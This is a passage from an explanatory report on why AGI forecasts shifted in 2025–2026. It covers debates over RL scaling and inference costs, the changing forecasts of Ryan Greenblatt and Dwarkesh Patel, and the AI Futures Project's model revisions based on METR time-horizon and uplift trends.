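Anyone who was extrapolating the faster METR trend therefore had a reason to return to the slower one. In the hand calculation for *AI 2027*, that change alone delays the superhuman coder by almost five years. Few forecasters would have changed their view that much, but a partial change could easily add the roughly two years by which many forecasts moved.

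80,000 Hours explained the shift in opinion by citing this argument, RL's weak transfer to tasks a computer can't check, and the slow spread of AI in workplaces. Wiblin took most of the figures from Ord. He said more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from longer thinking, which fits two of Ord's three benchmarks. He also said RL might use computation one-millionth as efficiently as pretraining. That goes further than Ord, who had compared only the most a model could learn from each method.

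Wiblin wasn't very confident in his explanation. AI companies had repeatedly scaled one thing until returns diminished and then found another. The timing is also a problem, since Ord's essays came out between September and December, after Lifland had pushed back his forecast in July for other reasons. Ord's work probably gave people better arguments for a change of mood that had already begun.

### Falling prices

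Epoch AI agreed with Ord that RL gains came largely from longer, more expensive chains of thought, but thought the expense would be temporary. Ord had compared models that were each the best available at release, but the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about five- to tenfold a year. It falls because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones and teach models to reason more briefly, and because chips and software improve.

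For example, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

An improvement that needs 30 times as much thinking, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did on the MATH problems, would become as cheap as today's models in about 18 months if costs fall tenfold a year, or about 25 months if they fall fivefold. One that needs 100 times as much would take between two and three years. Ord had also expected people to wait for prices to come down, so he and Epoch AI mostly disagree about the length of the delay. A delay of a year or two would still matter to anyone forecasting AGI by 2028.

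Costs fell much faster on ARC-AGI-1. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI matched o3's score for $11 per puzzle a year after o3's run at $4,500 per puzzle, a drop of about 400-fold. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* identifies the cheaper model as GPT-5.2 Pro. This drop is probably unusual, because the first run was extravagant and the ARC Prize Foundation believes later models had trained on similar puzzles. Epoch AI also cautioned that its own estimate might be too high, since small imitation models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

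### Wiblin's correction and the ceiling argument

In a February 2026 update to Wiblin's explanation, 80,000 Hours accepted Epoch AI's point about falling costs and reported that the data behind the one-millionth figure was thin. But Epoch AI had made that criticism of the 10,000-fold estimate. The one-millionth figure has a different weakness. It depends on Ord's guess about the length of an attempt and measures potential information rather than learning.

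The update also included an objection from several AI researchers that the discussion of efficiency missed RL's main benefit. They said older models could do programming tasks of up to about ten minutes but almost never succeeded at longer ones, however long they were allowed to think, and that RL had raised this ceiling to several hours. If so, comparing RL with longer thinking is misleading, because longer thinking could not have given the older models the same abilities.

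Experiments on mathematics and coding seem at first to contradict this. Researchers often use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, to estimate which problems a model can solve at all. If a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 60%, the model is 30 times as likely to solve the problem on a single attempt, but its pass@256 barely changes.

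RL can even lower pass@*k*. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, 2025) found that learning to solve some problems made models less likely to solve others. RL mostly reinforced correct answers the base model already tended to give, and suppressed rarer correct ones.

Later experiments found conditions under which RL does raise the ceiling. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), RL does so only when pretraining covered the task lightly and the practice problems are at the edge of what the model can do. Standard mathematics and coding problems do not meet the first condition. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds this edge, gives the model a teacher's help with problems near or beyond it, and then applies RL. It improved both single-attempt scores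 and pass@256 on three families of models.

On long tasks, reliability is also hard to distinguish from ability. If the 20-step task in the earlier example had 200 steps, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish about one attempt in 28,000. At 99% per step, it would finish about 13% of the time. RL that only made the model more reliable at familiar steps would therefore look like a higher ceiling on METR's tasks and be just as useful as one. For forecasts of automated coding, the researchers' objection is sound even if RL teaches the model nothing fundamentally new.

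### The argument in light of 2026

Growth in time horizons had not slowed by early 2026, which suggests that Ord's constraints were not limiting progress by then. o3 had a horizon of about 1.5 hours in April 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released less than ten months later, had a horizon of 14 hours, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Between those two releases, the horizon doubled about every three months.

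Ord's measurement of the first gains from longer thinking is still sound, but those gains were not the one-off that 80,000 Hours had feared. The LessWrong analysis found nearly the same doubling time under a strict spending limit, so agents could keep improving without becoming poor value. The claim that agents' hourly cost was rising with their time horizon now looks wrong, at least for the tasks METR tests.

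The evidence on RL is less clear. Companies don't publish how much RL they use, and progress in 2026 may have included the one or two further jumps that Ord allowed for. But the 2026 models show that the one-millionth figure was a poor predictor of how much RL could achieve. 80,000 Hours attributed the improvement to many small advances, including more efficient RL algorithms, a possibility Epoch AI had raised.

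Ord also assumed that growth in pretraining had stalled, which left RL and longer thinking as the main ways to use more computation. Anthropic's Mythos model, released about two months after Opus 4.6, cost about five times as much to use, which Todd took as some evidence that it was about five times as large. If he is right, companies had again found it worthwhile to build bigger base models. Todd also warned that such a large increase in training computation might be hard to repeat.

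The argument has held up best on the limited supply of chips. The cost of renting computing power had been falling about 30% a year, but in early 2026 it rose 30% in four months. However, the shortage came from demand for agents that were already useful. Todd estimated that Anthropic's agents could do an hour-long coding task for $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. At that price, a chip shortage limits how many people can use the best models long before it makes those models too expensive to be worth using.

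Scarce chips could still slow progress around 2030, as Todd warned in 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that a slowdown in chip purchases may delay AGI less than people thought, because with time horizons growing tenfold a year, progress may depend less on adding chips. The post makes this claim only for current conditions, and much of the progress it describes came while companies were still buying chips very quickly.

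## Ryan Greenblatt and Dwarkesh Patel, two individual forecasters

Forecasters became more cautious in 2025 partly because of rising costs. Many had also hoped that skills learned on problems with checkable answers would carry over to ordinary work, but they mostly didn't. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who tested Anthropic's prediction, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published their reasons as their views changed. Both grew more cautious in 2025 and more optimistic in 2026, though Patel's second change was much larger.

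### Greenblatt's forecasts in 2025

Greenblatt forecasts the full automation of AI research and development, which he defines as the point when an AI company could fire all the people doing that work and lose only about 5% of its speed.

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress. If companies greatly scaled up RL on programming tasks, models might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that summer. In August, he reported in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that this hadn't happened. Companies had scaled up RL a great deal and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, without any very large jump in ability. METR's time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. This modest acceleration might have been a one-time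 gain from o3, followed by progress at the old rate.

| Date of forecast | Full automation by the end of 2028 | By the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 50% |
| August 2025 | About 15% | 45% |
| Spring 2026 | About 26% | |

Greenblatt told a reader of the Redwood Research (2025) blog that the recent release of GPT-5 had prompted him to write up his update, but that most of the update came from earlier evidence.

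He expected horizons to double about every 170 days, so that models would reach an 80% horizon of one month by August 2029. Automating all research engineering would take roughly another two years, and automating the rest of AI research a further three months to a year and a half. Those estimates put full automation of AI research between late 2031 and early 2033, which fits the 45% chance he gave it of happening by the end of 2032.

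Automation by the end of 2028 would require much faster progress. Models would have to reach the one-month horizon by about the start of 2028, which meant their horizon would have to double every 96 days. Greenblatt gave that a 25% chance, and doubted that the remaining steps would fit into a single year even if it happened.

He moved half of the lost probability to between 2029 and 2032, raising his chance of automation in that period from 25% to 30%. The other half went to later or never, which rose from 50% to 55%. Steady progress at or above the trend had made him more confident that AI wasn't about to plateau, which partly made up for the missing jump.

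Some people replied that companies hadn't yet scaled up RL properly because they had spent the computation on poor environments (the practice tasks used in RL, with their software and automatic graders). They expected better environments to produce the missing jump. Greenblatt answered in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that companies had been improving their environments all along, and that those improvements were already part of the trend. He argued that advances often seem large enough to break the trend when you are working on them, but that the trend depends on a steady supply of such advances.

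He also expected little from fixing badly run training. Even if that made computation four times as effective, it would be worth only about half a year of progress.

He did think better environments would matter, since companies could afford a lot of them. A billion dollars, about a thirtieth of what he thought OpenAI might spend in 2025, would buy ten million environments at $100 each, or about an hour of an engineer's time per environment. But hiring people to build them would take a while, so he expected gradual gains.

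Treating new developments as part of the trend is a sensible default, and Greenblatt admitted that he had been too optimistic at the start of the year. But almost any development can count as part of the trend, so a forecaster who relies on this default will recognize a real acceleration late.

### Patel's case for continual learning

Patel reached a similar date from his own experience of using the models. He wrote in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to make them useful for his show. He had them tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. He was more bothered that they lacked continual learning, the ability to improve with practice. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what worked, whereas a model began every session with the same abilities.

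Patel compared users who rewrite their prompts to a saxophone teacher who gives each student only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never played either. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Patel thought nobody would learn to play Charlie Parker just by reading instructions, however good they became.

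He gave two dates at which he would take an even bet:

- **2028:** AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts and invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week.
- **2032:** AI can learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

Two Anthropic researchers had told Patel to expect AI to be able to do the taxes by the end of 2026. He doubted it because a model might have to work for two hours before a grader could tell whether it had succeeded, and because developers had no large set of computer-use data for pretraining. He also pointed out that two years had passed between GPT-4 and o1, although the idea behind o1 looked simple in hindsight.

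Patel's forecast covered a wide range of dates. He considered superintelligence in 2028 plausible, and expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, when companies could no longer quadruple training compute every year. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, forecast a later arrival on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He thought AGI was still a decade away because the remaining problems were solvable but difficult.

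### Possible substitutes for continual learning

Models learn within a session. When Patel wrote essays with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but its suggestions improved after he replaced them. The model lost what it had learned when the session ended. A longer context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, would delay the loss. Coding agents such as Claude Code summarize a long session and continue from the summary, and other tools save notes to files for later sessions.

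Patel thought these methods might be enough for software, where most of what matters is already text, but would be unreliable elsewhere. Even in software, Claude Code sometimes undid an optimization he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason. He still held this view in August 2026, when he repeated the saxophone example in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*.

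Frequent retraining is another possible substitute. Kokotajlo commented under the June essay that the daily retraining in *AI 2027*, partly on data from the model's own work, is a crude method that a better one replaces in mid-2027. He gave even odds of flexible learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's even-odds date, mainly because he expected automated coders to speed up the research it required.

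Greenblatt, who also commented, thought people learn on the job largely by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like RL. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but he saw both as differences of degree. For the podcast tasks, he thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little RL would probably work, though no company had made that easy for customers. He also thought programming agents mostly failed for other reasons, such as confusion. He thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best people.

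AI company leaders also disagreed. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever sided with Patel, while Amodei was more optimistic.

Retraining is a good answer for skills that many customers need. It is less convincing for what made Patel's editors valuable, because one small company provides few examples of its preferences, and those preferences change over time.

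### Transfer from checkable tasks

If RL on mathematics and code had produced general competence, companies would have got capable agents with little of this extra training. Researchers had some reason to hope for this. 80,000 Hours recalls that when developers fine-tuned earlier models to follow instructions, the skill generalized to almost everything users asked for.

By late 2025 it was clear that this transfer wasn't happening. A senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that his timelines had lengthened as a result. He had considered such transfer one plausible route to unexpectedly fast progress, and now thought it was basically ruled out.

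Companies instead trained models directly on agent tasks. SemiAnalysis, which covers the AI industry, describes firms that pay developers to copy websites such as DoorDash so that agents can practice on them. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI bought hundreds. Epoch AI notes that when a task has no reliable grader but people can easily produce good examples, a company can train the model to imitate them.

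Opinions changed again in January 2026, when many people thought Claude Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's agent products were overcoming the difficulty with independent work. 80,000 Hours attributed any such improvement to training specifically on that kind of work. The hoped-for transfer from other training had therefore not happened, but agents could still improve quickly as long as companies kept paying for training on the right tasks.

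In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel had argued that paying to drill models on Excel and web browsers was a bad sign. If models would soon learn on the job, the drilling was pointless, and if they would not, AGI wasn't close.

Patel gave the example of a dinner guest, a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the dinner said a model could easily learn this with training. Patel replied that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that most jobs involve a hundred such judgments a day. He argued that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each judgment.

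Patel wrote that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines had predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines had predicted. He rejected the explanation that businesses take time to adopt new technology. Companies hire strangers all the time, he argued, and an AI that could do the work would be easier to bring in than a new employee.

Patel now expected AGI, which he defined as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, in "the next decade or two". He expected the first partial versions of continual learning in 2026 and thought the human-level version might take another five to ten years, until about 2031 to 2036. His earlier date of 2032 falls within that range, so his forecast hadn't changed much.

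The argument about spending is weaker than the one about jobs. A company might buy Excel exercises because customers will pay now for a model that can use Excel, whatever the company believes about the next few years. Patel also considered the reply that companies only needed to build automated AI researchers, which could then work out continual learning. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people had failed to solve for most of a century.

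### Greenblatt's return to shorter timelines

Greenblatt changed his forecast mostly in February 2026 and explained why that spring in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had beaten his expectations twice in a row. He now put the doubling time for 2025 at about 3.5 months (106 days), much closer to the 96 days he had considered unlikely in August 2025 than to the 170 days he had expected. At that pace from August 2025, the 80% horizon would reach one month in February 2028, a year and a half earlier than he had forecast.

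He had also underestimated how well AI does on large software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected time horizons on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought they were around 20 times as long. Multiplying Claude Opus 4.6's 14-hour horizon on METR's tasks by 20 gives 280 hours, or seven working weeks. His own estimate ranged from a month to several years.

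One example was a C compiler, the program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run, which Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. In the schedule he had built for Anthropic's prediction, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had AI usually completing projects of this general kind, such as rewriting the compiler for the Rust language, in about October or November 2026. A C compiler is an easier project, and one success doesn't show that AI can usually complete such projects, but it came months ahead of a schedule Greenblatt had thought far too fast.

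The AI succeeds at these projects by writing tests and improving its work until it passes them, so it can recover from most mistakes. Easy checking therefore helps both during training and while the model is working. Redwood Research distinguishes tasks the AI can check for itself from tasks that only its trainers can readily check. Greenblatt thought models were much better at tasks they could check themselves than at tasks only their trainers could, and that the further drop to tasks nobody can easily check was smaller. If he is right, some of what looked like a failure of RL to transfer in 2025 happened because models had no way to check their own work as they went.

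Greenblatt tried this himself on two projects that he estimated would take 3 to 30 person-years each. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code quality was low. On a hard AI research problem, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. It was poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments. Greenblatt calls the missing ability "taste" and thought it was improving much more slowly than general skill as an agent.

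He didn't identify the projects, so outsiders can't check his estimates. But the contrast between the two kinds of work fits what other users had found. A model whose underlying abilities stayed fixed had completed months of work, which suggests that tests and notes can replace continual learning when the goal is precise enough.

Greenblatt also began forecasting a slightly weaker milestone, "AI R&D parity". An AI company reaches it when it would be better off firing everyone who can program or has done machine learning research than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave this a 30% chance by the end of 2028, with a median of early 2031.

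His median for TED-AI was about three and a half years after his median for parity, although he expected a wait of only about 1.75 years between the two if parity came before 2035. The medians are further apart because each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, and adding those delays pushes the later median back.

He called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they changed when he thought more about them. In the last week of writing, he moved moderately towards longer timelines without any new evidence. He still gave exact percentages because he thought rounding them would make them slightly worse.

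Greenblatt's forecast for full automation by the end of 2028 had therefore ended almost exactly where it began. His changes were small by the standard of the Augenblick and Rabin test, which adds up the squares of a forecaster's changes in probability. A forecaster who starts at 25% should expect a total of 0.1875 before the answer is known, or about 0.055 over the first 14 months if the movement is spread evenly over four years. The squares of Greenblatt's two changes add up to 0.022.

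### Patel's change of mind in November 2026

Patel changed his forecast much more. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. He thought AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Eleven months earlier, he had expected AGI, an easier milestone, to take a decade or two.

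He cited METR's November report on Anthropic as evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. He also cited Anthropic's own figures, in which Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

AI's progress in mathematics had persuaded Patel that this would continue. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems in a high school competition. In 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord had pointed out that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI had solved the prize problem without being able to do either.

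He thought this limitation would matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians often value a new theory more than a long list of proofs because they want to understand, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models smarter. Patel cited AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Many advances of this kind may come from persistence and from connecting existing ideas, which are AI's strengths.

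Patel still thought that models couldn't learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 couldn't yet be his video editor. But he no longer believed that AI needed this ability before it could automate research. He now expected automated research to make as much progress in one year as there had been between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and so to produce systems that could learn on the job. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo had made much the same argument in the comments on his first essay, and in December he had found it implausible.

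A better training method can help a model with both mathematics and video editing, even if skill at mathematics does not transfer to video editing. Patel's example was reasoning models, which researchers developed on high school mathematics and simple coding and which later became useful in many other areas.

One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel offered several measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had paid for, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic generation, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

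Other writers accepted that engineering would speed up but doubted that general superintelligence would follow. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, noted that people with long timelines expect the difficulty of collecting data outside AI research to hold AI back, and that faster research at Anthropic has no bearing on that. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expected models to be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years, but thought this would make experiments easier without producing a very different kind of model.

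Greenblatt's spring analysis shows another weakness in the comparison with mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but testing whether a new training method works at full scale can take a very expensive run. Greenblatt says most research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments or good judgment. He thought that, at its rate of improvement then, AI was at least several years from using expensive resources better than top human experts.

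But he also thought much of AI progress came from fairly routine research, so very fast engineers with only moderate taste could speed it up a great deal. Patel's date therefore depends heavily on how often results from small experiments hold in large ones.

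## The AI Futures Project's revisions from December 2025 to August 2026

The AI Futures Project relied more on a formal model than Greenblatt and Patel, who changed their dates mostly by weighing arguments. At the end of December 2025, it replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later. By April 2026 the authors had moved their own forecasts about a year and a half earlier, and in August they moved them slightly earlier still. The move to earlier dates is more informative about AI itself because it came mostly from new evidence, whereas the December delay came mostly from better modeling.

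### How the new model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages, the first of which ends with the Automated Coder. The simplest way to date that milestone is to extend METR's trend until it reaches the time horizon such a coder would need, which Kokotajlo put at an 80% horizon of three years. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Three working years of 2,000 hours each are 6,000 hours, or about 12.8 doublings from 49 minutes. At the group's estimate of 5.5 months per doubling, the coder would arrive 71 months after Opus 4.5, in October 2031.

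The full model replaces calendar time with effective compute, meaning the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in software. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute. The model uses the METR trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then calculates when a leading company will have that much. Shortages of chips, money, energy or staff can delay that date, but it can also come sooner if AI speeds up research or if horizon doublings get easier as horizons lengthen. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029, about two years before the date from the simple calculation, so he evidently expected the accelerating factors to outweigh the shortages.

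The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. At this point AI still lacks research taste, which Greenblatt had also found missing. The length of this stage depends partly on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated and how fast it improves. It also depends on how much automated coding helps. Writing experiments faster makes little difference if the company doesn't have enough chips to run more of them.

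In the third stage, AI has replaced the human researchers and improves itself. Better AI does better research, but each advance also uses up some of the easier ideas. To illustrate with invented numbers, each doubling of capability might take 40% more research effort than the last. If a doubling also improves AI's taste enough to get 60% more out of each experiment, the next doubling takes about 12% less time. If the gain is only 20%, the next doubling takes about 17% longer. In the first case, progress keeps accelerating without more chips, which the group calls a taste-only singularity. In the second, progress slows until the company can buy more chips.

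In some simulations, AI goes from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the process fizzles out. The group defines superintelligence as an AI that is ahead of the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 43% chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder. He raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

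### Why the dates moved later

With median inputs, the April 2025 model had forecast the Superhuman Coder for 2027 or 2028, while the new model gave 2032. The group attributed the difference mainly to how it modeled AI's help with AI research. It now expected AI to help less before coding was fully automated. It said these modeling improvements had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

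In the hand calculation for the old model, using Lifland's inputs and a constant doubling time, the coder arrived in June 2028 if AI helped as much as the original code assumed, and in July 2031 if it didn't help at all. Assumptions about AI's help could therefore move the date by up to three years, even if everyone agreed about what AI could do in 2025. The new model still includes some help, so its effect should be smaller.

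Part of the difference also comes from mistakes in the old model. Correcting them had already moved its time-horizon median to November 2029, nearly halfway to 2032.

Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, said that the people behind *AI 2027* had pushed their timelines out by one to two years to account for a factor they had missed in their first round of modeling. As AI improves, further improvements get harder to find, so a company may need a lot of AI help just to keep up its old pace. His figure covers only this part of the change in the model, so it doesn't contradict the total of three to five years.

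The forecasters' own estimates moved less than the model's output did. Lifland's median for automated coding went from 2030 in April 2025 to mid-2032, later than the new model's output of late 2030. He had also set his earlier forecast later than the old model's output, and was glad he had. He still worried about unknown errors, though less than before, and about a shortage of training data, which the model doesn't represent.

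For AGI, in the sense of TED-AI, the AI Futures Project recorded these changes:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo announced his August figure the day after talking with Greenblatt, and he recommended Greenblatt's update on GPT-5. In November he said events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland moved to 2035 because of early results from the new model.

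By December, Kokotajlo was deferring to the model over his own intuitions, which he wrote were probably wrong. He still felt that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, given how far agentic coding had come in the previous year. He was unimpressed by most arguments about the limits of current methods, but found two plausible: that AI models don't learn continually, as Patel had argued, and that they need far more data than people do.

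### How newspapers doubled the delay

Several news outlets reported the December model as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

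Lifland's median date for automated coding had moved back by about two years, and Kokotajlo's median date for AGI by two or three. Comparing these dates with the scenario's gives larger delays, around five years for coding and more than six for superintelligence, because 2027 was the authors' approximate mode, not their median. The reports therefore made the delay look roughly twice as long as it was.

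Some articles also implied that the authors had been confident about 2027, but Lifland told AXRP that nearly everyone on the team saw it as one of the most likely years, a much weaker claim. In December, he gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085 or never. In response to the articles, the group changed its website to show Kokotajlo's results by default, so that readers would stop mistaking Lifland's for his. The group was right about the statistics, but readers were likely to treat the year in its scenario's title as its forecast.

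### Coding agents in early 2026

By the time those articles and Wiblin's explanation of the 2025 slowdown came out, programmers had started to change their minds about coding agents. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Andrej Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop" in October 2025, but two months later called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

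METR's first trial, using tools from early 2025, found that AI made experienced open-source developers about 19% slower. For its next trial, which began in August 2025, METR recruited 57 developers and again randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten who had been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero.

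METR thought the true effect was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Such tasks would have shown the biggest benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed to the refusals, but it attributed them mainly to higher expectations of AI.

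Claude Code reached more than $2.5 billion in annualized revenue in early February, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Anthropic's total revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was above $10 billion.

### The April reversal

In that update, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

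Most of the reasons concerned METR's measurements. In January, METR had released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, which was too short to measure better models well. *METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post that put growth at tenfold a year, gives doubling times on the new tasks of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone.

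The group also reanalyzed older results and added new ones for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

The simple extrapolation from Opus 4.5 shows which of Kokotajlo's changes mattered most.

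| 80% horizon needed | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.8 | October 2031 |
| 3 years | 4 months | 12.8 | March 2030 |
| 1 year | 4 months | 11.3 | August 2029 |

The faster doubling time brings the date forward by 19 months, and the lower requirement by another six. The total effect in the full model was smaller, about a year and a half, probably because AI's help and easier doublings had already shortened the last part of the timeline.

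The evidence for the doubling time is also the most open to question. METR's measurements of Opus 4.6 differ a lot depending on the success rate. The model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier, but its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, compared with 66 minutes for GPT-5.2. (The 14-hour figure given earlier for the 50% horizon predates a correction METR made to its measurements in March.)

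The 80% horizon also grew more slowly than the 50% horizon over the longer period between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which were a little under a year apart. The 80% horizon doubled about every five months, and the 50% horizon about every three. The comparison is rough because it mixes two versions of METR's tasks. But Kokotajlo stated his requirement as an 80% horizon, and growth on that measure looks closer to his old doubling time than to his new one. At five months per doubling, starting from Opus 4.6, a one-year horizon would arrive in July 2030 instead of September 2029.

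One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that the 80% horizon had returned to its earlier slope after o3, once developers had used up the easy gains from scaling RL. Another pointed out that a METR employee suspected measurement noise in the recent 50% figures. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 61 hours, so noise could explain much of the jump. METR reported that even the new tasks were nearly too easy for the best models.

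The group cited revenue and everyday use, which are useful evidence because they don't depend on METR's tasks. It also cited its estimate that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in 2028. It gave a little weight to AI company researchers who still expected automated research even sooner. On balance the revision seems justified, though the reasons based on METR's tasks overlap so much that they amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

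### The uplift method

By August the group wanted a method that relied less on time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about how much doublings would speed up, and different assumptions could change the forecast by years. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other methods, using coding uplift and revenue.

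Coding uplift covers only the software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group tracks uplift minus one and assumes that it grows exponentially. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

*d* × log₂( (*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1) )

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a required uplift of 20x, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and so reaches the requirement in May 2028.

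The requirement is easier to estimate than a time horizon, and errors in it affect the forecast less. In the full model, uplift at the Automated Coder is 32x, which Kokotajlo thought slightly too high because AI can do some coding tasks less efficiently than people do. Using 32x in the simple model would delay its date by only about four months.

Today's uplift and its growth rate are harder to estimate. Kokotajlo treated METR's second trial, which implied an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, as a lower bound. At the high end, Anthropic's technical staff reported a mean of 4x in a survey. Kokotajlo also had a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7x for AI research labor as a whole. The table shows how different inputs would change the May 2028 date, with the requirement held at 20x.

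| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 5 months | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 7 months | February 2029 |

### Is self-reported uplift inflated?

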